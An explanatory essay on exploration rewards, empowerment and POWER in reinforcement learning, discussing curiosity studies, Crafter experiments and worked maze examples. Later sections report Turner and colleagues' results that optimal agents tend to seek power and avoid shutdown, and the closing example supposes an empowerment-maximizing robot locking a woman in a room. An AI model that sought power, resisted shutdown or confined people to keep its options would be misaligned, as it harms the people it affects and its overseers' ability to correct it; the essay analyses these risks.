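An agent can learn to control things without any reward for control. If there are ten rooms behind a locked door that the agent has never opened, a reward for seeing new rooms gives it enough incentive to learn to use the key.

### How the rewards work

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, mention two common visit-count rewards, 1/n and 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a state. With the second, the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Counting stops working when the agent sees images, because it hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice.

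Prediction error avoids this problem. The reward is the squared error

r = ‖f(s, a) − e(s′)‖²,

where e(s′) is a list of numbers that summarizes the next observation and f(s, a) is a model's prediction of that list. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, compared several kinds of summary. Predicting the raw pixels worked badly, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error. A network with random, untrained weights produced surprisingly good summaries. Another good kind came from a network that learns to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it, and so tends to keep the things that the agent can affect.

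Random network distillation (RND) doesn't predict the future at all. It uses a network g with random weights that never change, and trains another network, ĝ, to copy g's output on the observations the agent has made so far. The reward is the copying error,

r = ‖ĝ(s′) − g(s′)‖².

The output of g has no meaning, but ĝ copies it well only for observations similar to those it was trained on, so a large error indicates that the agent is seeing something unfamiliar. The reward requires no lookahead because it depends only on what the agent has just observed.

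Coverage rewards aim to increase the entropy of the agent's visits,

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

where p(s) is the share of all visits that went to state s. For images or joint angles, where exact repeats are rare, a program can use the distance to the nearest earlier states instead of counts. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* that a method named Active Pre-training (APT) does this after a network has turned each observation into a point.

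### Visiting states and being able to reach them

A plus-shaped maze with a middle cell and four dead ends shows how these rewards differ from empowerment. At each step the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring cell. From the middle it can reach all five cells in one step, so its one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits. From a dead end it can only stay or go back to the middle, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

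An agent that always seeks the highest one-step empowerment goes to the middle and stays there, so the entropy of its visits is close to zero. An agent that maximizes coverage divides its time equally among the five cells, for example by waiting four steps in each dead end before it crosses the middle to the next. The entropy of its visits is 2.32 bits, but it spends four-fifths of its time in dead ends, so its empowerment averages only 1.26 bits. A count-based reward leads to similar behaviour because the reward is always highest in the least visited cell. An agent rewarded for prediction error soon learns the whole maze and then gets no reward.

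Suppose that one dead end contains a key, which opens a door to 20 more cells. Visiting all 25 cells equally often would give an entropy of 4.64 bits, so the agent that maximizes coverage has to use the key. The empowerment agent stays in the middle because it looks only one step ahead, and it can reach five outcomes from there but only three from the dead end with the key (stay, leave or take the key).

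Once the agent has explored the new cells, however, a count-based reward for entering them is small, so the agent has little reason to keep the key. An empowerment agent with a long enough horizon would keep it, because the key still lets it reach those cells. Novelty rewards can therefore make an agent gain control without making it keep that control.

### Exploring games without a task reward

*Montezuma's Revenge* works much like the maze with the key. Its first level has 24 rooms, some behind locked doors. Burda and colleagues trained agents there on the RND reward alone, without the game's points. The agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. They also scored points, since they had to pick up keys to reach new rooms, and four of the five runs with the best settings peaked at 6,700 points. But their scores weren't consistently high. Burda and colleagues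 explain that the agents had no incentive to keep using objects once that became repetitive.

In the larger study from the same year, Burda and colleagues used prediction error as the only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Their best agents scored more points than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. They suggest that game designers arrange their worlds to guide players through them, so an agent that looks for new things often ends up where the designer put the points. In a few games, however, the curious agents did worse than random play.

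The agents also learned to avoid dying, although Burda and colleagues had removed the usual incentive to stay alive by letting future rewards continue into the next game. Death still sent the agent back to the start of the game, which it could predict well. In *Breakout*, for example, the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks, and the pattern of remaining bricks grows more complicated during the game. Losing the last life restores the complete wall, which the agent has seen many times.

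This reason to survive depends on what happens after death. In Crafter, a player who dies starts again in a newly generated world with an empty inventory. The new map immediately offers new places to visit, so novelty gives the agent a reason to survive mainly when its tools and materials would lead to even newer things. "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" also argues that an exploring agent should not be too averse to dying. It gives the example of a player who could reach a suspected secret room through a tricky manoeuvre that might end the game. She might never try it if she counted a game over as the end of everything.

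Crafter was much harder for these methods than most Atari games. When Hafner trained agents on it without a task reward, RND had an overall score of 2.0 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for random play. Plan2Explore, which learns a model of the game and uses it to plan for experiences that should be informative, scored 2.1 per cent, so lookahead added very little in this test. Both kinds of agent still occasionally collected coal, placed furnaces or made stone swords, which all require several earlier steps.

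### The noisy-television problem

The noisy television attracts an agent because its static keeps prediction error high. Burda and colleagues list four possible causes of a large prediction error: too little experience, randomness in the world, a model that is too simple or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find a good model. Only the first cause means the observation is novel, but the agent gets the same reward for the error whatever its cause.

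Visit counts have the same weakness if the agent counts pictures, since every random picture is new. Nearest-neighbour rewards can have it too, because random pictures tend to be far apart. RND's prediction target is deterministic, since g always gives the same output for the same picture. But a random picture may still be unlike those ĝ was trained on, so the error can stay high for a long time.

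In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) tested how much noise matters in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to back up one slope to climb another. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table gives average coverage over five runs for five of the rewards they compared.

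| What the agent receives a reward for | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in its predictions | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance in time from earlier states in the episode | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| RND error | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error on features tied to its own actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Every reward did worse with noise, including RND. Performance dropped most for the method that predicts only features connected to the agent's actions. This method should filter out static on an ordinary television, but here the agent itself switched on the noise. Random numbers therefore reliably indicated that it had used the extra control, which is probably why the features still included them.

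Learning Progress Monitoring, Hou and colleagues' own method, is at the top of the table. Its reward is the error expected from the previous version of the model minus the current model's error, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Static gives no reward on average, because the model predicts it equally badly before and after an update. A transition gives a reward only while the model is still learning to predict it. The method did best under noise, but its results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points) that its lead over disagreement is uncertain. Without noise, it came fifth of the seven methods.

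In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, the same method reached 1,434 with a wall of random pixels in the middle room. It reached 1,340 when the noise was a random photograph shown whenever the agent chose to do nothing. Without noise, the reward for distance in time did slightly better.

Empowerment avoids ordinary static, which the agent's actions don't affect, but it has a similar weakness. Belikov points out that an agent maximizing empowerment can get stuck playing with a switch that has many settings, because the switch is easy to control and responds predictably. He doubts that changing the reward can solve this, because every information-based reward has a version of the problem. He suggests changing the environment instead, so that actions use up energy and an agent low on energy loses some of its control. The agent would then have to leave the switch from time to time to recharge.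 Belikov proposes this as an experiment and reports no results. If it worked, it would also give the agent a reason to seek resources.

### Side effects on the task

An exploration reward can also change how an agent performs a task it could have learned without one. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes et al., 2025) mentions RND agents that stayed close to hazards because being there was rare and therefore earned a high exploration reward. The RND researchers named this behaviour "dancing with skulls".

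To measure such effects, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues used small grid worlds where the agent gets a task reward for reaching a goal, and a larger one for arriving sooner. They mostly chose worlds that agents can usually learn from the task reward alone, so they had normal behaviour to compare with. Then they added other rewards, including ones based on visit counts and prediction error, and trained ten agents with each.

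The added rewards helped when the goal was behind a locked door. In an 8-by-8 grid, two of the ten agents with only the task reward never learned to reach the goal, while agents with added rewards based on visit counts or prediction error succeeded sooner and more reliably. In a 16-by-16 grid, only agents with visit-count rewards ever learned the task, and only four of the ten that received those rewards without further correction succeeded.

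In a world of four connected rooms, both of these rewards lowered the average task reward and didn't even improve coverage of the map. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues think the rewards probably distracted the agents.

Fully trained agents also differed in how much time they spent in each cell, measured on a scale from 0 for identical behaviour to 2 for no overlap. Agents with a bonus based on visit counts differed from those with only the task reward by 0.40 to 0.62, depending on the world, and agents with a bonus based on prediction error differed by 0.27 to 0.77. Two agents trained on the task reward alone would probably also differ somewhat, since training is partly random.

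Generalized Reward Matching is meant to prevent these side effects. Like potential-based shaping, it adjusts the added reward so that the best policy for the task remains the best policy overall. Six agents with visit counts learned the large locked-door world with it, compared with four without it. But in three of the four worlds compared, it made agents with visit counts behave less like agents with only the task reward. The guarantee covers the best possible policy, and agents with limited training often learn a different one.

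### A reward for unpredictable futures

Mohamed and colleagues designed a reward that considers what might happen after the current step as well as what the agent has already seen. Their method, C-TeC, trains a network to judge whether a later state is a likely continuation of the current state and action. The reward is high when the later states look like unlikely continuations. If the network were perfect, the average reward would be

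r(s, a) = H(S₊ | s, a) + E[log p(S₊)],

where S₊ is a later state and p(S₊) is how common that state is in the agent's stored experience. The first term rewards an uncertain future, and the second rewards a future made up of states the agent has been in before. C-TeC therefore doesn't send the agent directly to unknown places. Mohamed and colleagues explain that it favours states that are familiar but hard to reach from the current one.

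One experiment with C-TeC used a small tree of states. At one branching point, attempts to move further down failed nine times out of ten, but the agent could still reach several different states. The agent trained on C-TeC learned to stay at the branching point, while an agent rewarded for its distance in time from earlier states kept trying to move towards the bottom of the tree.

Staying where many futures are possible resembles maximizing empowerment, but C-TeC doesn't require that the agent can choose among those futures. A wind that scatters the agent evenly over 13 cells leaves it with no empowerment, but if the cells are equally familiar, a perfect version of C-TeC that looks one step ahead would reward the wind 3.70 bits more than a step with a single certain result. C-TeC doesn't reward television static in this way, because its network learns to ignore images that don't help it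 recognize later states. When Mohamed and colleagues added a noisy region to a grid of 256 by 256 cells, the agent still visited every cell.

C-TeC opposes part of what empowerment rewards. Over a whole run, a perfect version would minimize the mutual information between the agent's current states and actions and its later states. Yet agents trained on C-TeC learned to gather materials and make things in Craftax-Classic. They unlocked more achievements than agents trained on RND, prediction error or a count-based method, but fewer than Ji and colleagues' empowerment agents. An objective nearly opposite to empowerment can therefore also produce many achievements, which is another reason not to measure empowerment by counting achievements.

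In this game, the reward also depended mostly on the very near future. Mohamed and colleagues weighted later states by a discount factor of 0.3, which puts 70 per cent of the weight on the nearest one. But they trained the policy with a discount factor of 0.99 over a billion steps of play, so training could still connect early actions with much later rewards.

In robot tasks, the agents gained some influence over their surroundings. A simulated humanoid escaped from a U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall, which agents trained with the other methods never learned to do. A robot arm moved a cube to about 135,000 different positions during training, nearly four times as many as with an older method based on prediction error. However, this doesn't show that the arm could move the cube to a chosen place, since an arm that knocked the cube around at random could also produce a large count.

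### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) directly compared people with agents trained to explore and agents trained on a task reward in the game Crafter. They made the game easier by lengthening the days and removing five of the most advanced actions. The human players were 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12, who played for up to 20 minutes. They watched a short video about the controls but received no goal and saw no score.

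They trained three kinds of agent, 13 of each, for a million steps per agent. One kind received the novelty reward NovelD, which uses RND to find the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar regions and rewards the agent for crossing it. Another received the coverage reward APT. The third received a task reward of 1 the first time it reached each achievement in an episode, plus 0.1 whenever its health rose and minus 0.1 whenever it fell. Agents that acted at random provided a baseline.

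The researchers then measured the entropy, information gain and empowerment of everyone's play. They reduced each state to what the player was facing, what was in the inventory and whether a status such as health or food had just increased. They left out movement and calculated the measures as follows:

- Entropy is H(S) over all the states the player visited, using the formula above.
- Information gain is the increase in log(1 + N), where N is the number of times the player has tried an action in a state. The researchers averaged this increase over all the actions in an episode and then over all episodes. The first try adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the tenth about 0.10.
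- Empowerment is the one-step channel capacity of each state, which they computed with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm from the outcomes the player had observed. They then added up the values of all states.

Adults had higher entropy and empowerment than the children and all the agents. Their information gain was also higher than the agents' but about the same as the children's. Twenty minutes of play is only 6,000 steps at about five steps per second, so the agents had more than 160 times as much practice as the people. But many of the people had played Minecraft before, which must have helped. Each agent was also measured on 25 episodes from throughout its training, including early ones when it still acted mostly at random, so the results don't show how well the agents played at the end.

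Agents trained on NovelD and agents trained on the task reward had similar entropy and empowerment, and both had higher empowerment than the children. APT agents did worse than both other groups of agents on every measure, even entropy, which their reward was supposed to increase. One possible reason is that APT measured distance using its own learned summary of the game, while the researchers mostly counted differences in the inventory, so an agent could visit very different states by APT's measure but similar ones by the researchers' measure.

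People with higher entropy and empowerment also tended to unlock more achievements, but information gain was not related to achievements. Lidayan and colleagues point out that a player can raise information gain by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions have no effect. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily throughout. The researchers suggest that coverage may be a better guide early in exploration and empowerment later, but they didn't train an agent that switched from one to the other.

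The correlations partly result from how Lidayan and colleagues defined the measures. A player who makes a pickaxe unlocks an achievement and also enters a new inventory state, which tends to raise entropy. Total empowerment also increases with the number of different states a player has tried actions in. The researchers assumed that every next state was equally likely for actions the player had not tried. Taken literally, this gives almost one bit of empowerment to a state where the player tried one action and saw one result, because that result is easy to distinguish from an outcome spread over hundreds of states. They describe their measure as experienced empowerment, which reflects how much controllable territory a player has passed through. An agent could therefore have a high total while spending most of its time in states where it could do very little.

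This makes the similarity between NovelD and the task reward less surprising, since both encourage an agent to reach many inventory states and so raise the total. The result supports the idea that seeking novelty can lead an agent to gather and use materials, but it doesn't show that the agent could produce a particular outcome when it needed to. The study didn't include an agent trained on empowerment, so it can't show whether empowerment would have led to more control than novelty did.

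The comparison shows that an agent doesn't need an intrinsic reward to gain this kind of control. Agents trained on the task reward did better than the novelty and coverage agents on most of the researchers' measures of achievements unlocked, and they unlocked about as many per episode as adults did, on average. Crafter's achievements cover almost everything meaningful that a player can change in the game, so a reward for achievements is close to a reward for control. A task reward for something else, such as standing on a particular square, might not lead an agent to collect anything.

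People may also have relied on explicit goals, which none of these rewards provides. Lidayan and colleagues recorded what the players said to themselves and found that children who more often stated a goal, such as needing wood, also unlocked more achievements per episode (a correlation of 0.8). This analysis was exploratory and covered only ten children, so it can't show whether stating goals helped them or whether better players talked about goals more.

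## Do these objectives lead to the states that a far-sighted planner would choose?

A far-sighted planner goes to the trees if its goal is wood and to the caves if its goal is iron, so an objective that ignores the goal can't send the agent to the right place in both cases. But an agent sometimes has time to prepare before it learns its goal, and then even a perfect planner has to choose a state that suits many goals. Empowerment would be a good substitute for planning in that situation if it favored the same states. Novelty and coverage rewards are harder to judge this way, because they keep the agent moving and don't rate a state by what the agent could do from it.

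Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, analyse a planner of this kind. Their examples include a driver waiting for the next passenger and an empty restaurant that expects a range of customers. The agent knows how likely each possible reward function is, and at step t someone tells it which one is real. From then on it follows the best policy for that function. Until then, it should maximize the expected value of

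(1 − γ) Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) + γᵗ⁺¹ POWER(sₜ),

where the sum runs from step 0 to step t. R̄(s) is the reward of state s averaged over all the possible reward functions, so the sum is what the agent can expect to collect while it waits. The other term depends only on the state in which it learns its goal. If every state has the same average reward, the agent collects the same amount wherever it waits, and the planner simply wants to be somewhere with high POWER.

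### Most goals favour open options

POWER comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, who wanted to formalize the idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s, a discount factor γ and a probability distribution over reward functions R, they define

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the value of s to an agent that follows the best policy for R, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a discounted total into a reward per step.

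Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead agent stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 0.5, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can choose between two permanent states will take the better one, which is worth 0.667 on average. With three states the average is 0.75, and with k states it is k/(k + 1).

Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. Because there are infinitely many reward functions, they define "most" by taking a function and rearranging its rewards among the states. Most reward functions favour a choice if, whatever the starting function, that choice is optimal in at least as many arrangements as the alternative.

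Consider a robot that can either shut down for good or keep running and settle in one of two rooms. It is judged only by its long-run average reward, so only the reward of its final state matters. Rewards of 0, 3 and 7 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, so the robot should keep running in the other four. With 99 rooms, it should keep running in 99 per cent of arrangements.

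The proof pairs each arrangement in which shutdown is best with one in which running is best, by swapping the rewards of shutdown and the first room. The arrangements that favour the second room are left over, so running is best in more arrangements than shutdown. This pairing requires the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one. For an agent that maximizes long-run average reward, only the permanent patterns of behaviour, such as staying in one place or going round a loop, have to match. If the agent discounts later rewards, the routes to those patterns have to match as well, which is much harder to satisfy. With a discount factor of 0, the agent considers only the next state, so if rewards are independent and identically distributed, the number of options beyond that state makes no difference.

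One corollary is that agents maximizing average reward tend to avoid terminal states, which they cannot leave. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with *Pac-Man*, using the game's rules but not its usual score. If stepping left gets the player killed by a ghost, that step leads to a single final screen, while other steps lead to thousands of possible long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are nothing like the real score.

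The theorem covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent fully observes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends it to many procedures that don't make optimal decisions. The theorem does not answer Thorstad's question of how much power an agent would pursue.

An action that leads to more POWER can also be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 0.75 and another to a POWER of 0.667, yet the action with less POWER is optimal with probability two-thirds. These numbers would arise in a building where the agent can go either to a lounge or straight to a fork that leads to two permanent rooms. From the lounge, it can stay forever or walk on to the fork. The lounge has more POWER because all three final states are available from it, but stopping there is a detour unless the lounge is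 the best of the three. An agent that already knows its goal should usually go straight to the fork, while one that is still waiting for its goal should wait in the lounge.

### Counting outcomes and averaging over goals

POWER depends on a distribution over goals, while empowerment is defined without goals and measures how many distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about through its choices. In the simplest worlds, both measures rank states in the same order. If each choice leads with certainty to a different permanent end state, k end states give log₂ k bits of empowerment and, with the random rewards above, a POWER of k/(k + 1). Both rise with k, but doubling the number of end states always adds one bit of empowerment, while the gain in POWER shrinks from 0.133 when going from two end states to four to only 0.001 when going from 512 to 1,024.

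Turner and colleagues object that empowerment overlooks some kinds of control. For example, suppose two buildings each have two halls and two exits. In the first, each hall leads to a different exit, while in the second, either hall leads to both exits. In both buildings, an agent at the entrance can reach two places in one step and two places in two steps, so its empowerment is one bit at either horizon. But it can choose the hall and the exit independently only in the second building. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, POWER at the entrance is about 0.617 in the first building and 0.667 in the second. The version of empowerment that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use would also distinguish the buildings, because it counts whole paths, and the first building has two while the second has four.

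POWER can also change much more after an irreversible move than after a reversible one. If an agent can step back and forth between two states and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, Turner and colleagues prove that the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. At a discount factor of 0.99, neighbouring cells of an open room therefore differ by at most 0.01, and cells ten steps apart by at most 0.1. A move that leaves the agent with one permanent end instead of two lowers POWER by 0.167 at any discount factor.

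A far-sighted planner that is waiting for its goal thus gains little from standing in the middle of a room, since it can walk there when needed. Keys, one-way doors and death matter much more. An agent that maximizes empowerment over a short horizon can instead put a central position first, like the one in the plus-shaped maze that stayed in the middle and never fetched the key. With a longer horizon, empowerment also varies less across a room, as in the ten-by-ten example.

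### Empowerment as a radius

Researchers had noticed for years that highly empowered states tend to be central ones. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove what they are central to. They define empowerment over skills and don't fix the horizon. An agent follows a skill from a starting state and stops at a random moment, where the discount factor determines how long it usually continues. Each way of behaving gives a probability distribution over the states where it might stop. All the distributions that the agent can produce from state s form a set, P(s), and

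empowerment(s) = min over q of max over p in P(s) of D(p‖q).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)], which measures how badly a forecast q fits a true distribution p. Suppose an observer must forecast where the agent will stop without knowing which skill it is using. The forecast with the smallest worst-case error is the centre of the set, and that error is the set's radius, which equals the agent's empowerment.

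In the middle of the plus-shaped maze, an agent looking one step ahead can choose any of five cells. The observer's best forecast gives each cell a probability of one-fifth, so the error, which is the radius, is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, whichever cell the agent picks. From a dead end the agent can choose between two cells, so the best forecast gives each a probability of one-half and the radius is 1 bit. The centre is a forecast, not a place in the maze. The middle cell scores well because the set of futures available from it is large.

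Ji and colleagues show the difference in a five-by-five grid with a key at the top of a hallway. The agent starts at the bottom and cannot enter the areas on either side without the key. Their empowerment-maximizing agent fetched the key before going to the middle of the grid, where far more futures are available with the key than without it.

They also express empowerment as time saved. Suppose the agent's goal is to end in a particular state, and it can retry from the same starting point without limit. In the middle of the maze, an agent that picks skills at random needs five attempts on average to end in a given cell, while an agent that uses the right skill needs one. The logarithm of this ratio is again 2.32 bits. More generally, empowerment is the average reduction in the logarithm of the expected number of attempts, for the best possible skills.

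This explains why doorways score well, because the agent's choice there decides which side it ends up on. Ji and colleagues tested this on eight-by-eight grids with a wall and one opening. At a discount factor of 0.95 (an average of 19 steps before the agent stops), empowerment was high around the opening wherever they put it. At 0.5 (an average of one step), this held only when the opening was in the centre. When the opening was in a corner, the middles of the two halves scored higher. An agent with the shorter horizon would then settle in one half of the grid, away from the only route to the other half.

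These calculations relied on planning, so they did not save the computation it takes. For every starting state in the open five-by-five grid, Ji and colleagues drew 500 random reward functions, used an optimizer to find the best behaviour for each, and ran the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm on the results. They could have estimated POWER with no further planning by averaging the optimal values for the same 500 functions.

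### A guarantee for unknown rewards

Salge and colleagues proposed in 2013 that empowerment leads to behaviour that is useful for many different goals. Ji and colleagues prove a limited version of this for worlds with finitely many states. The agent has a set of skills. It then learns the rewards and picks the skill that does best under them. Let J be the average reward it gets this way, and let I be the mutual information between the skill and the state where the agent stops. They prove that

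J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8.

Here I is measured in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats, so the right-hand side comes to about 0.34 for each bit. Each state's reward is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so an agent with only one skill would get zero on average, and anything above that comes from being able to choose. The bound holds for any set of skills, so it applies to the effective empowerment of a trained agent as well as to the best possible skills. It doesn't apply to a network's estimate of I if that estimate is too high.

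The proof compares the reward from a single skill with the average reward over all skills. Mutual information can be large only if some skills lead to a mix of states noticeably different from the average mix. Random rewards will usually make one of these two mixes better than the other, and the agent can choose the better one. The proof assumes that rewards vary equally in every direction, so that any difference between the mixes has a fair chance of changing the reward.

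The guarantee is weak when there are many options. If an agent can reach any of K permanent end states with certainty, and only the end states count, the guaranteed average reward for two end states is 0.34, while the true average is 0.80. For a hundred end states, the guaranteed average is about 2.3 and the true average is 25. Ji and colleagues likewise found in their examples that the bound was closest to the true value when the agent had strong control over a few distinct outcomes.

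These rewards grow partly because of how the theorem scales them. With N equally weighted states, each state's reward has a variance of N. Ji and colleagues chose this scaling so that splitting a state into two copies would not change the rewards an agent can expect. If each state's reward had a variance of 1 instead, the guarantee would shrink by a factor of the square root of N. With a million states, ten bits of empowerment would then guarantee an average reward of only 0.003, though the agent might do far better.

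### Two sure options or three unreliable ones

A lower bound doesn't establish which of two states is better, because the state with the lower guarantee may do better in practice. Ji and colleagues compare a world with two permanent end states, each of which an agent can reach with certainty, to a world with three, each of which it reaches on 77 per cent of attempts. The first world gives more empowerment, but the second gives a higher expected reward. This reversal depends on how the rewards are scaled, because their variance is 2 in the first world and 3 in the second. With equal variances, the first world would also give the higher expected reward (0.564 against 0.550).

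A small change makes the reversal independent of the scaling. The following calculation is not from the paper. Suppose an agent must wait in state A or state B until it learns its goal. From A, it can reach either of two permanent end states with certainty. From B, it can aim for any of three other end states, and it reaches the one it aims for with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1.

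The empowerment of A is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. In B, the agent conveys the most information by aiming at each end equally often, which gives the outcome an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Once the aim is known, 0.922 bits of uncertainty about the outcome remain, so the empowerment of B is 1.585 − 0.922 = 0.66 bits. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore waits in A.

Now let the five ends have independent rewards from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The better of two such rewards is 0.564 on average, which is what the agent can expect from A. The best of three is 0.846. The agent in B aims at the best of its three ends and receives

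0.8 × best + 0.1 × each of the other two = 0.7 × best + 0.1 × the sum of all three.

The sum averages zero, so B is worth 0.7 × 0.846 = 0.592, and the planner waits there. For the planner, having a third chance at a good end more than makes up for the misses, but the misses greatly reduce the information that actions in B can convey.

The choice also depends on what kind of goals the planner expects:

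| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.66 bits |
| Expected reward, standard normal rewards | 0.564 | 0.592 |
| Expected reward, rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| Expected reward, one of the five ends holds a prize of 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Expected reward, one of the five ends costs 1 | 0 | −0.06 |

In the last row, A is better because the agent can always avoid the bad end, while from B it sometimes lands there by accident. None of these sets of goals favours a particular end, yet they don't all lead to the same choice. Empowerment gives only one ranking, so it can't be right for all of them. The theorem about most reward functions doesn't determine the choice between A and B, because the uncertain outcomes of B don't contain a copy of the certain outcomes of A.

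With normal rewards, B becomes the better place to wait once the agent hits its target more than 77.8 per cent of the time, but B's empowerment exceeds A's only above about 89.6 per cent. The two criteria therefore favour different states over a fairly narrow range, and at 80 per cent the planner loses only about 5 per cent of its expected reward by following empowerment. This failure is mild, but it occurs in a tiny world with an exact model and no preferred states.

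### Differences that don't matter to the goal

Much larger failures are possible when states are continuous, because skills can then differ in ways that hardly matter, like the robot's 1,024 knee angles. Ji and colleagues analyze K skills that lead to K different points inside a ball of radius ε. These skills give the agent γ log₂ K bits of empowerment, where γ is the discount factor. But if the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε. With 1,024 skills, a discount factor of 0.95 and a radius of 0.001, the agent has 9.5 bits of empowerment, but choosing the best skill instead of the worst increases its expected reward by less than 0.002.

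Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* why this can make empowerment useless for comparing states. Suppose an agent has a fixed number of skills and acts without randomness in a deterministic, continuous environment. If no two skills pass through exactly the same state after the start, the mutual information is at its maximum, even if the paths are very close together, so a state in a cramped corner can have the same empowerment as one in an open hall.

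To fix this, they add random noise of a fixed size to the agent's actions, so each skill leads to a range of possible states instead of a single path. Skills whose ranges overlap are hard to tell apart, so the skills have to lead further apart to score well. The noise on the classifier's inputs in SEE serves a similar purpose.

Maximizing empowerment in a finite world can also lead an agent to the wrong state if the goal concerns only some of the states. Suppose an agent can wait at a control panel that sets lamps to any of 16 permanent patterns, or at a fork between two permanent exits. Empowerment is 4 bits at the panel and 1 bit at the fork. If the goal will concern only the exits, and their rewards are independent and standard normal, the fork has an expected value of 0.564 and the panel has an expected value of 0.

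Ji and colleagues prove that an agent's skills can all earn the same reward, however high its empowerment is. For any number of skills K, they construct a finite world where this happens and the skills convey γ log₂ K bits. The rewards vary from one draw to the next, but only in ways that the agent's choice of skill doesn't affect. The paper's bound on J still holds in a weaker form, multiplied by the square root of the rewards' smallest variance in any direction. If the rewards don't vary at all in some direction, the guarantee is zero.

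A result about "most reward functions" would also mislead a designer here. If the 18 final states have 18 different rewards, a lamp pattern has the highest reward in 16 of every 18 arrangements, so most arrangements favour the panel. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice, because designers usually try to specify a good reward. POWER can avoid the problem if it averages over goals that concern only the exits. Empowerment can avoid it only if someone restricts what counts as an outcome, as Ji and colleagues did when they counted only the inventory in Craftax-Classic.

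### When empowerment is a good substitute

The case for empowerment is strongest in a deterministic world where choices lead to permanent end states, each end state is equally likely to matter, and the planner is patient enough to ignore rewards along the way. If the horizon is long enough to reach those end states, empowerment and POWER rank states in the same order, because both depend only on how many end states the agent can reach. An agent that maximizes empowerment in such a world will keep the key, stay out of the trap and avoid shutdown for the same reasons as a planner that does not yet know its goal.

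When outcomes are partly random, empowerment will usually still distinguish a state with many good options from one with hardly any. It is less reliable when the agent has to trade the number of options against its control over them, as in A and B. In worlds with continuous positions or many irrelevant details, empowerment's usefulness depends mainly on the noise and the variables that the designer chooses.

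There is less evidence about learned estimates and realistic tasks. Garg and colleagues trained an empowerment estimator only on recordings of simulated environments, then used its estimates in training agents to reach goals in those environments. This sped up learning on some tasks and made little difference on others, which suggests that empowered states are often useful places to explore from. But these agents knew their goals during training, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent that sought empowerment before knowing its goal copes better once it learns the goal.

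Empowerment is a poor guide to where an agent should go if the agent already knows its goal. An agent sent to fetch wood doesn't need to stand where it could fetch iron just as easily, and it wastes time by going there. For such an agent, empowerment is useful mainly as an estimate of value at the end of a short search, where the agent can't yet see how the task will continue.

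## What happens when other agents share the environment?

Besides gaining control over things, an agent that shares its environment may gain control by leaving another agent with less. Empowerment's definition doesn't rule this out, because other agents count as part of the environment. Anything they do that the agent can't foresee is noise in the channel between its actions and its later state, just like wind or slippery ice.

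In a made-up example, a robot stands beside a doorway and can either stay or go through. A woman keeps walking in and out of the same doorway and blocks the robot half the time. The robot has as much control as the agent whose jumps across the gap failed half the time. The table shows how the robot's empowerment depends on what she does.

| What the woman does | Robot's empowerment, one step ahead |
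|---|---|
| Walks in and out, blocking the robot half the time | 0.32 bits |
| Stands in the doorway all day | 0 bits |
| Sits in a side room that the robot has locked | 1 bit |
| Steps aside whenever the robot approaches | 1 bit |
| Steps aside and also holds open a door the robot can't open | 1.58 bits |

The robot's empowerment is the same whether the person is locked up or steps aside, because it doesn't count her loss of control. A robot that maximizes empowerment would therefore choose whichever was easier or lasted longer, and locking her up is more reliable than depending on her to keep stepping aside. In the last row, the robot has a reason to leave her free, because she can help it more by cooperating than she could locked up.

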